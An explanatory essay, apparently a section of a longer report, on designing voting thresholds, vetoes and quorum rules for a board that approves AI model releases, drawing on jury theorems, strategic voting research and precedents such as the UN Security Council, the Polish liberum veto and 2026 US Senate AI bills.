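A short derivation explains the pattern. Approving a model risks the cost of a false approval, C, multiplied by the probability that the model is unsafe. Refusing it risks one unit multiplied by the probability that it is safe. Approval is therefore the better choice when the odds that the model is safe are greater than C to 1. Each yes vote multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, because yes votes are that much more common for safe models. Each no vote multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which is the same as dividing by 3.5. With prior odds O and k yes votes out of nine,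 the board should approve if

O × (0.8/0.3)ᵏ × (0.2/0.7)⁹⁻ᵏ > C.

If the odds of safety are 9 to 1 before the vote, a 5–4 vote for approval lowers them to about 8 to 1. A 6–3 vote raises them to 75 to 1, a 7–2 vote to 705 to 1 and an 8–1 vote to about 6,600 to 1. Each change from a no to a yes multiplies the odds by 9.3, so the harm of a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection has to rise roughly ninefold to justify requiring one more yes vote.

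Nobody can say whether approving a dangerous model is 100 or 300 times as bad as delaying a safe one, but the drafters only need the right order of magnitude, because seven votes is the right threshold for any ratio between about 75 and 705. Being wrong about the prior odds is no more serious. If half of all applications were unsafe instead of a tenth, each of the three thresholds would rise by one vote.

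The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the general result. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved that the best rule gives each member a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. It then adds the logarithms of the prior odds and of the ratio between the stakes. By this formula, a member who is right 90% of the time should have twice the weight of one who is right 75% of the time. If everybody is equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule becomes an ordinary threshold. In the notation above, approval should take more than this share of n votes:

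½ × [1 + (ln C − ln O) / (n ln(p/(1 − p)))].

Nitzan and Paroush assume that a member is equally good at judging both kinds of case. The invented board breaks that assumption because its members are right about 80% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. If they were right 75% of the time about both, the best thresholds would be five, six and seven instead of six, seven and eight. Yes votes are weaker evidence when members approve too readily, so the board should require more yes votes.

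*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalises the earlier results. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) restates the theorem for members whose accuracy differs between the two situations. One of its examples is a juror with great faith in human nature, who recognises the innocent more reliably than the guilty.

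A fraction copied from another organisation can be badly wrong for a board of a different size. With the invented members, 9-to-1 odds and a cost ratio of 100, a board of three should require all three votes. A board of nine should require seven, or 78%, and a board of 99 only 57, or 58%. Larger boards collect more evidence, so a smaller share of the votes is enough to overcome the initial caution. In Nitzan and Paroush's *Are qualified majority rules special?*, the best majority depends explicitly on the board's size, as well as on the members' ability and any prior bias towards the status quo.

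At the other extreme, a false approval could do so much harm that no vote would justify approving the model. Even nine yes votes leave the invented board's odds at about 61,000 to 1. If a false approval could kill millions of people, the drafters might reasonably require a higher ratio, and under the formula the board would then refuse every application. Nitzan and Paroush show in a corollary that the decision-maker in this case does best to ignore the consultants. A board would need better evidence about such a model before approving it, since a larger majority wouldn't be enough. Different dangers also justify different thresholds, which matters when choosing rules for training runs and releases.

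### Evidence that misleads everyone

All these calculations assume that members make mistakes independently, which is unlikely on a real board. Its members would probably read the same test results from the same evaluators, and many would have trained in the same few laboratories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared influences like these usually make people's errors coincide, even if they never speak to each other. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may still have relied on the same faulty test.

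Suppose that for 10% of unsafe models, the shared evidence is so misleading that all nine members vote yes. They judge the other 90% as before. The board now approves 18.9% of unsafe models with a five-vote threshold, 12.3% with six and 10.4% with seven. Even unanimity, the strictest threshold, only lowers the rate to just over 10%.

Of the 100 unsafe models in 1,000 applications, ten now get through under every rule. At a cost ratio of 100, those ten cost 1,000 units, whereas refusing all 1,000 applications would cost 900. The board would therefore do better to approve nothing, at least until it had a more reliable test.

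A unanimous yes also becomes weaker evidence of safety than an 8–1 vote. If members' errors are independent, nine yes votes are the strongest possible sign of safety. But if a misleading report can lead all nine members to vote yes, the odds of safety are only about 12 to 1 after a 9–0 vote, compared with about 7,300 to 1 after an 8–1 vote, because the dissent shows that the report did not mislead everyone.

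*When consensus acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about panels that somebody may have captured, for instance by bribing or threatening the judges. An honest panel and a captured one look most alike when they are unanimous, so the best rule can be to acquit a defendant whom every judge wants to convict. The paper's historical example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea. An AI board shouldn't reject every application that wins unanimous approval, since one member could cast a token no to rescue it. The board could instead respond to a unanimous approval by checking whether all nine members relied on the same test, and order a second test if they did.

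A second test helps only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If two test teams each wrongly report 10% of unsafe models as safe, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake on only 1% of unsafe models. If the second team reruns the first team's software, it may repeat nearly all of the first team's mistakes. For most boards, paying for a separate evaluation is probably more useful than debating whether to require seven votes or eight.

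Adding members who share the same sources won't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between two assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, that members judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Independence is plausible only when the calculation accounts for everything the members have in common, including misleading evidence. But members who have seen misleading evidence are likely to be wrong more than half the time, which violates the second assumption. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but rejects the idea that a large enough group is infallible.

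### Why unanimity can make members less careful

Requiring all nine votes minimises false approvals if everyone votes honestly. But members who understand the rule may stop voting honestly, even if they all want the same thing.

Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only when the other eight vote yes. If any of them votes no, the model fails anyway, so a member who has found something worrying in the test results needs to consider only the case where all eight approve. In that case, eight competent people have found the model safe, and the odds that it is safe are about 6,600 to 1 even after counting the member's own doubts. At a cost ratio of 100, the sensible vote is therefore yes.

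But every doubtful member can reason this way, and if they do, eight yes votes no longer mean that eight people found the model safe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in "Convicting the Innocent" (1998). They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody has a reason to change their own while the others keep theirs. In their equilibrium, jurors who privately think the defendant is innocent sometimes vote to convict. A jury that must be unanimous can then convict more innocent people than one with a lower threshold, and also acquit more guilty ones. As the jury grows, the chance of error goes to zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

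If the same method is applied to the invented board, with 9-to-1 odds and a cost ratio of 100, members with doubts vote yes about 36% of the time in equilibrium.

| Rule and behaviour | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, honest members | 13.4% | 0.002% |
| Nine votes, strategic members | 29.1% | 0.47% |
| Seven votes, honest members | 73.8% | 0.43% |

When members vote strategically, a board that requires unanimity approves slightly more unsafe models than one that requires seven votes, and fewer than half as many safe ones.

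The comparison is fair even though the members in the last row vote honestly, because a threshold of seven gives them no reason to do otherwise. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich credit David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with showing that honest voting is an equilibrium under the best threshold when members are equally competent and share the same goal. For example, the vote of a member with doubts decides the outcome only if six others vote yes and two vote no. Adding the member's own doubts makes it 6–3, with odds of 75 to 1. That isn't enough when the cost ratio is 100, so the member should vote no, which is also the honest vote.

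Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich extended this work to members of unequal ability. They found that the best threshold is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in some mix of the two, so drafters don't have to predict how members will vote. The result assumes that everyone wants the right decision and that each member's opinion is a plain yes or no. It can fail when members have different degrees of confidence, as real experts do.

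Strategic voting can also improve a decision. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two members of a three-person committee are wrong a third of the time and the third, an expert, is never wrong. If everyone votes honestly, a simple majority gets eight cases in nine right. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the expert decides every case correctly. The example is artificial, but it shows that the harm under unanimity comes from a badly chosen threshold and that strategic voting isn't necessarily a problem.

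### Does discussion solve the problem?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out two features of real juries, mistrials and limited communication between jurors. Peter Coughlan argued in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) that including them changes the answer. He considered each feature separately and, in both cases, identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. In these honest-voting equilibria, he found, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

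A mistrial matters because 49 states require juries in serious criminal cases to be unanimous for either verdict, according to *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026). A split jury therefore results in a mistrial instead of an acquittal. This means a doubtful juror's vote also matters when the other 11 want to acquit, because voting to convict could prevent a correct acquittal. That gives the juror a reason to vote honestly that the simpler model lacks.

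A board that rejects any model without a unanimous vote lacks this protection, so the original criticism applies to it more directly than to most American juries. A board that sent split cases back for more testing would be closer to Coughlan's version, depending on what its charter requires after a failed vote.

The result changes if members can communicate before they vote. Suppose the nine members hold a straw poll before the formal vote, and all agree on the odds and the cost ratio. If seven say yes and two say no, everyone can see that the evidence is good enough, and the two doubters join the majority. If only six say yes, everyone votes no. The board behaves as if its threshold were seven, although the charter requires nine. Nobody gains by hiding doubts, because every member wants the group to act on all the evidence.

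This depends on the members agreeing about how cautious to be. Suppose one member thinks a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, and the others think it is 100 times as bad. After a 7–2 poll, the stricter member blocks the model. The discussion is supposed to collect what members know, but a colleague who expects this block has a reason to keep quiet about a worrying result, so that the poll comes out 8–1 and the stricter member agrees.

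Coughlan showed in 2000 that complete honesty can be impossible in the classical model when members' standards differ. But Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, find that members can share everything they know once the model allows for how consistent the pieces of information are with each other. Feddersen, quoted in Chen's *Judging the jury vote* (2002), says that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less well than some people had thought. On balance, discussion can remove the strategic problem, but it works best on a board whose members already want much the same thing.

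Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave people private, imperfect clues to which of two situations was real, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Groups of three or six needed either a majority or unanimity to "convict". Only some groups could deliberate before voting.

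Under unanimity, a large fraction of the participants whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction.

One possible explanation is that a single member who always votes according to the evidence has great power under unanimity. If the other eight members of the invented nine-member board follow the strategic equilibrium, one such member lowers the false approval rate from 0.47% to 0.26%, below the 0.43% of the seven-vote rule. But unanimity still refuses 73% of safe models.

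The experiment is good evidence that people vote strategically, at least in small groups with little at stake. It is weaker evidence about an AI board, whose members would discuss a case for weeks and answer for the result in public. The experiment also suggests that critics of unanimity shouldn't rely too much on the claim that a unanimity rule increases false approvals. The more dependable objection is that the rule would block many safe models whether members vote honestly or strategically.

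### Members who want different things

The jury theorem assumes that voters disagree about a fact. Two engineers, for example, may disagree about whether a safeguard will stop users from obtaining instructions for a weapon. Both want to know the answer, and counting votes is a reasonable way to combine what they have learned. But a rival developer who votes no to delay the applicant gives the board no information about safety. Counting more such votes doesn't make the decision more accurate, and a higher threshold means fewer of them are needed to block approval.

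Members can also agree on the facts and have no commercial interest, but weigh the two errors differently. The threshold then determines whose level of caution prevails. If nine members have shared all their evidence and each votes according to a personal standard, the member with the middle standard decides under a five-vote rule, the third strictest under a seven-vote rule, and the strictest under unanimity. Raising the threshold can therefore change whose values the board applies, as well as how much evidence it demands.

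A charter can reduce this problem by stating in advance how many times worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to reject a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, approval makes sense only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 1%. If a public authority or the charter's drafters set that limit, members can vote on whether a model meets it. They will still bring their own values to ambiguous cases, but they won't have to decide from scratch how much risk the public should bear.

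Fear of blame may push independent members towards refusal, and this fear can be stronger on a large board. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* gives the example of the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. An adviser on a large panel can vote no to avoid blame if a drug later causes severe side effects, knowing that one vote rarely changes the result.

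Drafters should allow for fear of blame before setting a high threshold, because members who fear blame would already be supplying some of the caution the threshold is meant to provide. If this fear lowered the invented members' probability of voting yes to 0.7 for safe models and 0.2 for unsafe ones, the best threshold at a cost ratio of 100 would fall from seven to six. If the threshold stayed at seven, the board would approve only 46% of safe models.

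The classic analysis of voting rules for people with openly opposed interests is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They ask which rule a person would choose before knowing which later votes they would win. The person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms a person suffers from decisions on which they were outvoted. These fall as the required majority rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone who expects to be harmed can refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the required majority, steeply near unanimity, where each member can demand a favour in return for consent.

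The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, which is one point on the curve. Decisions that could badly hurt the losers should have a higher threshold than routine ones.

Their argument fits individual AI models poorly. External costs reach zero at unanimity only if everyone affected has a vote, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm would have no seat on the board. Nine developers could unanimously approve a release that put the public at risk. Refusing approval also harms some people, so a single member's objection doesn't only protect people.

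Decision costs include vote trading. If a rival developer's vote is essential, the rival can withhold it until the applicant promises to support the rival's next model. A lower threshold makes this harder because the applicant can look for another vote. Barring developers from voting on individual applications also makes it harder, because they are the most obvious vote traders. Giving one member a veto would bring the problem back, because that member's vote would always be essential.

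Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off is more useful for general safety standards. These burden all developers at once, and developers can reasonably ask for protection against a rule that a bare majority designed to hurt them. But a high threshold also makes whichever standard the board adopted first hard to change. If changing a standard takes seven votes out of nine, three members can stop the board from tightening one that has turned out to be too weak.

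## Should one member be able to veto?

A veto lets one member block a decision. A charter can give this power to every member, to a small group or to a single named member.

A veto protects whatever happens when the board decides nothing, so it isn't necessarily the cautious option. One objection stops a release if the developer has to wait for approval, but it stops a halt if the developer may go ahead unless the board orders one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would create a veto of the second kind by letting either the United States or China cancel a pause on a training run.

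### The unilateralist's curse

The best case for a veto starts from the unilateralist's curse, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their example, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, and the temperature drops for everyone. A real example is Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released them, and it took only one who thought it harmless.

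As an argument for a veto, the reasoning has six premises:

1. Several actors can each take a step alone, and the step affects everyone.
2. Each actor estimates whether the step would do good, and some estimates are too high while others are too low.
3. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is favourable, so the most optimistic actor decides.
4. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of actors.
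5. Nobody can undo the step afterwards.
6. Going ahead wrongly does far more harm than holding back wrongly.

The conclusion is that anyone who sees a danger should be able to stop the step.

Bostrom and colleagues argue for the first four premises with a simple model. If each actor has probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of N actors takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of their examples, each actor has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50% with four actors and, by the same formula, 79% with nine. Everyone in the model wants only the common good, so the problem doesn't depend on greed or recklessness. It is worse when nobody can undo the step, but a milder form remains when somebody can.

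The model fits frontier AI fairly well now. Each company largely decides for itself whether to release an AI system, and nobody can take back published weights once people have copied them.

But the first five premises show only that no company should decide alone, not that each should have a veto. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors hold a majority vote and accept the result. The outcome then depends on the middle estimate, so one unusually optimistic actor can't force the step on everyone. They describe a veto as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", because it lets the most pessimistic actor decide. The case for a veto therefore rests on the sixth premise, that a wrong approval is so much worse than a wrong refusal that the most pessimistic actor should prevail.

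Another objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably opposed a leak. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some defiance was a useful correction. Neither side has counted the cases. Even if most unilateral acts turned out well, that would be weak evidence about releasing a model that could cause a much larger and permanent loss.

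### How often a veto blocks safe models

Suppose each member of a nine-seat board wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, independently of the others. The probability that nobody objects to a safe model is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If every member has a veto, the board therefore blocks 37% of safe models.

| Members with a veto | Each wrongly objects to 1% | to 5% | to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
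| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 9 | 9% | 37% | 61% |

The nine-member board would keep its false refusals below 10% only if each member wrongly objected to no more than about 1.2% of safe models, an error rate few people achieve on difficult judgments.

Requiring two members to object before the board refuses helps much more, cutting the share of safe models blocked from 37% to 7%. However, it also lets more unsafe models through. If each member notices the danger in half of unsafe models, the share that gets through rises from 0.2%, where all nine miss the danger, to 2%, where no more than one notices it.

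The better rule depends on the stakes. If nine in ten applications are safe, the odds that a model is safe are about 153 to 1 after eight members approve it and one objects. A single objection should therefore block approval if approving an unsafe model is more than 153 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That ratio is plausible for a model that could cause mass deaths, so giving every member a veto could be justified.

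This reasoning assumes that objections are honest. If the lone objector is a rival developer that would object to any model from a company ahead of it, only the other eight votes count as evidence. Those votes imply odds of about 1,500 to 1 that the model is safe, but the veto still stops it.

A developer with a veto could delay a competitor alone. If three rivals each had a veto and each independently objected to one application in five for commercial reasons, they would block about 49% of applications, regardless of the test results. A rival could also privately threaten to object, persuading the applicant to withdraw and leaving no vote on record.

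Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an honest veto holder could correct for its own pessimism by considering only the case where everyone else approves, as a strategic voter would under a unanimity rule. They doubt that people can do this reliably, and the method wouldn't restrain a rival that wants the delay. They also discuss excluding from the vote anyone who plans to ignore its result. That seems even more sensible for vetoes, because otherwise a developer could veto other companies' models and still ignore vetoes of its own models.

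### The UN Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a single permanent member can defeat a resolution that the other 14 support. An elected member can block a resolution only if at least six other members also decline to vote for it.

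The Council doesn't treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27, read literally, requires that member's concurring vote. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. In March 2011, for example, Russia and China abstained on the resolution that authorised force in Libya, and it passed with ten votes. A veto holder can therefore express doubts without stopping a decision. An AI charter that requires a named member's agreement should specify whether an abstention counts as agreement.

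Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain, but only on certain decisions about peaceful settlement, and members rarely invoke the rule. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. A developer with a veto on the board could likewise protect itself unless the board's charter had a stricter recusal rule.

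On the Shapley–Shubik index, each permanent member of the UN Security Council has 19.6% of the voting power and each elected member has 0.19%, about a hundredth as much. An elected member casts the deciding vote only if all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members have already voted yes. The index treats every vote as a yes or a no, so it ignores abstentions. A single veto would also concentrate power on a smaller board. If approval on a nine-seat AI board took five votes and had to include one named member, that member would have 56% of the power and each of the others less than 6%.

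In April 2022 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted Resolution 76/262 in response to the use of the veto in the Security Council. The Assembly's president must convene a debate on the situation within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already discussing it in an emergency special session. The resolution also invites the Council to send the Assembly a report on the veto.

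The Assembly's debate can't reverse the veto. Permanent members now have to expect public criticism. This may have prevented some vetoes, but any effect is hard to see. The United States vetoed drafts demanding a ceasefire in Gaza in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The UN's founders accepted the veto mainly because the great powers wouldn't have joined without it. A leading AI developer, or the government of the country where most leading developers are based, could make a similar demand. The board's drafters would then have to decide whether a board with that member and its veto would be better than a board without that member. It could be better even if the veto made individual decisions worse.

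### The Polish liberum veto

In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one deputy could end a session by declaring that he didn't allow it to continue. Deputies adopted the session's laws as a single package at the end, so the objection also voided everything they had already agreed on.

This power, the liberum veto, grew out of an older tradition of bargaining until nobody objected. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session past its usual six weeks and then left. The chamber accepted that his objection was enough to end the session. Later deputies ended sessions early, and in 1688 the Sejm collapsed before electing its speaker.

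About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and around a third of them passed no laws. In the 30-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, historians usually count only one Sejm that passed any. A great landowner or foreign court could stop a reform by winning over one deputy, which was much easier than winning over a majority. Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto because it kept their neighbour weak.

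The nobles could avoid the liberum veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose Sejm decided by majority. The constitution of 3 May 1791 finally abolished the veto, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken all of the Commonwealth's territory.

Historians disagree about how much the veto contributed to this collapse. In the late nineteenth century, the Kraków school, which included Michał Bobrzyński, blamed the Commonwealth's own institutions. The Warsaw school, which included Tadeusz Korzon, put more weight on foreign aggression and the reforms already under way. Some later scholars think the unanimity rule served a purpose. The economist Dalibor Roháč used Buchanan and Tullock's theory to argue that it protected a religiously divided nobility from hostile majorities.

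The first partition of Poland also makes it difficult to blame everything on the veto. Russia, Prussia and Austria, which had used the veto to prevent reform, took large territories in 1772 and then wanted the Sejm's consent. They avoided the veto by getting that consent from a Sejm that met as a confederation, where no single deputy could block a decision.

The Sejm is an extreme precedent, but an AI board could share two of its weaknesses. An objection to one model shouldn't cancel unrelated decisions, which would happen if members could only veto approvals as a package. And anyone who wants to stop the board will target whichever veto holder is easiest to bribe, threaten or persuade.

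### Unanimous consent in the US Senate

The US Senate still uses a form of unanimity to save time. A senator can ask to pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, and the request succeeds unless one of the 100 senators objects.

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Democratic senator Mark Warner made such a request for an AI safety bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*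 (Belmore, 2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as the other sponsors.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed. Roll Call reports that he thought the bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties.

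Two weeks earlier, another Republican, Rand Paul, had blocked a bill from his party colleague John Kennedy that would have required developers of advanced models to install a "kill switch". According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should first understand the technology better, and worried that the requirement would cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Both objections left developers free to continue as before, so a veto over new rules worked against caution.

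However, an objection blocks only the fast route of unanimous consent. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes a bill that failed to pass that way in September but received a floor vote later that month. The bill then failed despite a 57–43 majority because it needed 60 votes to advance, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Blocking it on this slower route took 41 senators instead of one. But the majority leader usually controls the timetable, so a senator in the minority like Warner can't count on getting a floor vote.

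Cruz's objection probably made little difference to when the bill could have become law, because the House had already left Washington until after the November elections and couldn't have passed it before then. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Cruz has said he hopes both parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, but legislation will still be hard to pass, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

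An AI board could borrow the Senate's two routes. Routine applications would pass if no member objected within a week, and a single objection would send an application to a full vote. Any member could therefore insist on a proper examination, but no member could refuse a model on their own. The charter should schedule the vote automatically, which the Senate does not do.

### Vetoes with limits

Drafters who want more protection than that can give some members a restricted veto, such as one allowed only on stated grounds. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, uses this approach for a government official. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

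If the rules limit vetoes to stated grounds, a member cannot openly object to a competitor's price or market share. But a rival can present a commercial objection as a safety concern, so somebody other than the objector has to check whether the grounds apply. In the European Economic Community, the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966 let governments insist on unanimity when "very important interests" were at stake. Each government judged its own interests, so the condition had little force. The grounds can also be too narrow. A rule that allows vetoes only for "imminent" danger might not cover a training run whose dangers would appear only a year later.

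Written reasons make a veto easier to challenge. Cruz explained his objection, but senators don't have to. CNN's *Lone GOP senator blocks bipartisan effort* (2026) reports that Mike Lee stopped a bill to protect the Kennedy Center from demolition without giving a statement on his opposition. If an AI board required reasons, the applicant would know what to fix, and other members could see whether a developer on the board objected only to models better than its own. Reasons that described how to misuse the model would have to stay confidential. A bad reason would still stop the release unless somebody could reject it.

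A time limit on vetoes prevents one member from blocking a model permanently. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. If any of nine members could suspend a release for 30 days, and each independently objected to 5% of safe models by mistake, safe models would wait an average of 11 days. The charter should allow only one suspension per application, because three rivals taking turns could otherwise delay a model for 90 days. Even a month's delay may help a competitor, and it does little for safety unless somebody uses the time to run another test.

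An override lets the other members overrule an objection. If every member of a nine-seat board has a veto and seven votes override it, the result is a seven-vote threshold with an extra round of discussion. The effect is different when only one member has a veto. The table uses the invented board from the discussion of thresholds, whose members each approve 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones.

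| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes, no veto | 98.0% | 9.9% |
| Five votes, one member has an absolute veto | 79.2% | 5.8% |
| The same veto, but seven of the other eight can override it | 89.2% | 5.9% |
| Six votes, no veto | 91.4% | 2.5% |

Adding the override lets the board approve ten more safe models in every hundred and hardly any more unsafe ones. But an ordinary six-vote rule approves even more safe models and fewer unsafe ones. When members are equally good judges, there is no reason to give one of them a veto.

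The comparison changes if the veto holder is an expert who approves 95% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones. The overridable veto then approves 96.5% of safe models and 2.1% of unsafe ones, compared with 93.6% and 1.6% under a six-vote rule with the same expert on the board. The overridable veto approves more of both, so the choice depends on how harmful it is to block a safe model compared with approving an unsafe one.

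Giving vetoes only to independent members would stop companies from using a veto to delay a rival, but it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. If five independent members each had a veto and wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, together they would block 23% of safe models, and fear of blame could push that figure higher. Requiring any two of the five to object would reduce the 23% to about 2%. It would also help guard against weak arguments, because one member would have to persuade another, and anyone trying to capture the veto would have to win over two people instead of one.

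## What happens when too few members attend or the vote falls short?

So far, every member of the invented board has attended and voted yes or no. Real members resign, fall ill, stand aside from a case or stay away on purpose. Even when everyone attends, a vote can end without enough support for any decision.

### Blocking by staying away

A quorum stops a few members from acting in everyone's name. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, calls it a "protection against totally unrepresentative action". If a nine-seat board required no quorum and decided by a majority of votes cast, two members could meet during a holiday and approve a release 2–0.

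But a quorum also lets a minority block decisions by staying away. If the nine-seat board has a quorum of six, four absentees stop all business, because only five members are left. On a board of n seats with a quorum of q, it takes n − q + 1 absentees to do this.

A quorum rule can let opponents block a release by staying away when they would lose the vote. Suppose a nine-member board has a quorum of six and approves releases by a majority of votes cast. Five members favour a release and four oppose it. If everyone attends, the release passes 5–4. If all four opponents stay away, the meeting has no quorum and the release fails. If one of them attends to vote no, that member completes the quorum and the release passes 5–1.

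Drafters can remove the incentive to block approvals by staying away if they set the quorum no higher than the number of votes approval requires. If approval takes six votes out of all nine seats, four members can already block a release by voting no, so a quorum of six gives absentees no extra power over approvals. Absentees could still block other decisions, such as a pause in a training run, if four members who expected to lose the vote stayed away.

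Legislators have often tried to block a vote by staying away. The Texas House of Representatives needs 100 of its 150 members present to vote, and in August 2025 more than 50 Democrats left the state to stop it from voting on a new electoral map. They came back after two weeks and the map passed, so they gained only publicity and a short delay. A boycott by too few members to prevent a quorum doesn't even delay the vote. In November 2026 every Democrat on the US Senate Commerce Committee stayed away from a vote on a nominee to the Federal Communications Commission, and the Republicans approved her without them, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*.

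Legislatures and companies have dealt with missing quorums in several ways. Members of the US House of Representatives used to sit silently through roll calls to deny the House a quorum, until Speaker Thomas Reed began recording them as present in 1890. Oregon's voters decided in 2022 to bar legislators with ten or more unexcused absences from serving another term. Many companies let a shareholders' meeting that lacks a quorum reconvene a week later with whoever attends. An AI board could safely copy that last rule if approval required a fixed number of votes, regardless of how many members attended. If the charter required six votes, for example, five members at a reconvened meeting could discuss a model and order more tests, but they couldn't approve it.

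### Empty seats

Vacancies cause more trouble than absences. A nine-member board with a quorum of six falls short less than 1% of the time if each member independently misses one meeting in ten. If two seats are vacant and the charter still requires six members, the board falls short 15% of the time.

The charter could instead require two thirds of the filled seats. With seven members left, five would be enough, and the failure rate would be under 3%. But this rule has no lower limit, so if the board shrank to three members, two would be a quorum. A charter can combine the two methods by requiring two thirds of the filled seats but never fewer than five members.

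Replacing a quorum based on the number of sitting members with a fixed number can leave a body unable to act, as happened at Taiwan's 15-seat Constitutional Court. Two thirds of the sitting justices used to be enough to hear a case. An amendment of December 2024 required at least ten justices to hear a case and nine votes to strike down a law (Hsu, *Op-ed*, 2025). The court had only eight justices. The government and the opposition-controlled legislature couldn't agree on new ones, so the court stopped work for a year, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court strikes down law which had paralyzed it* (2025).

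On 19 December 2025, five of the eight justices struck down the amendment while the other three boycotted the proceedings. According to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026), the five found that legislators had passed it without proper discussion and that it obstructed the court's work. But the old rule didn't clearly allow five justices to decide the case, since two thirds of eight is six.

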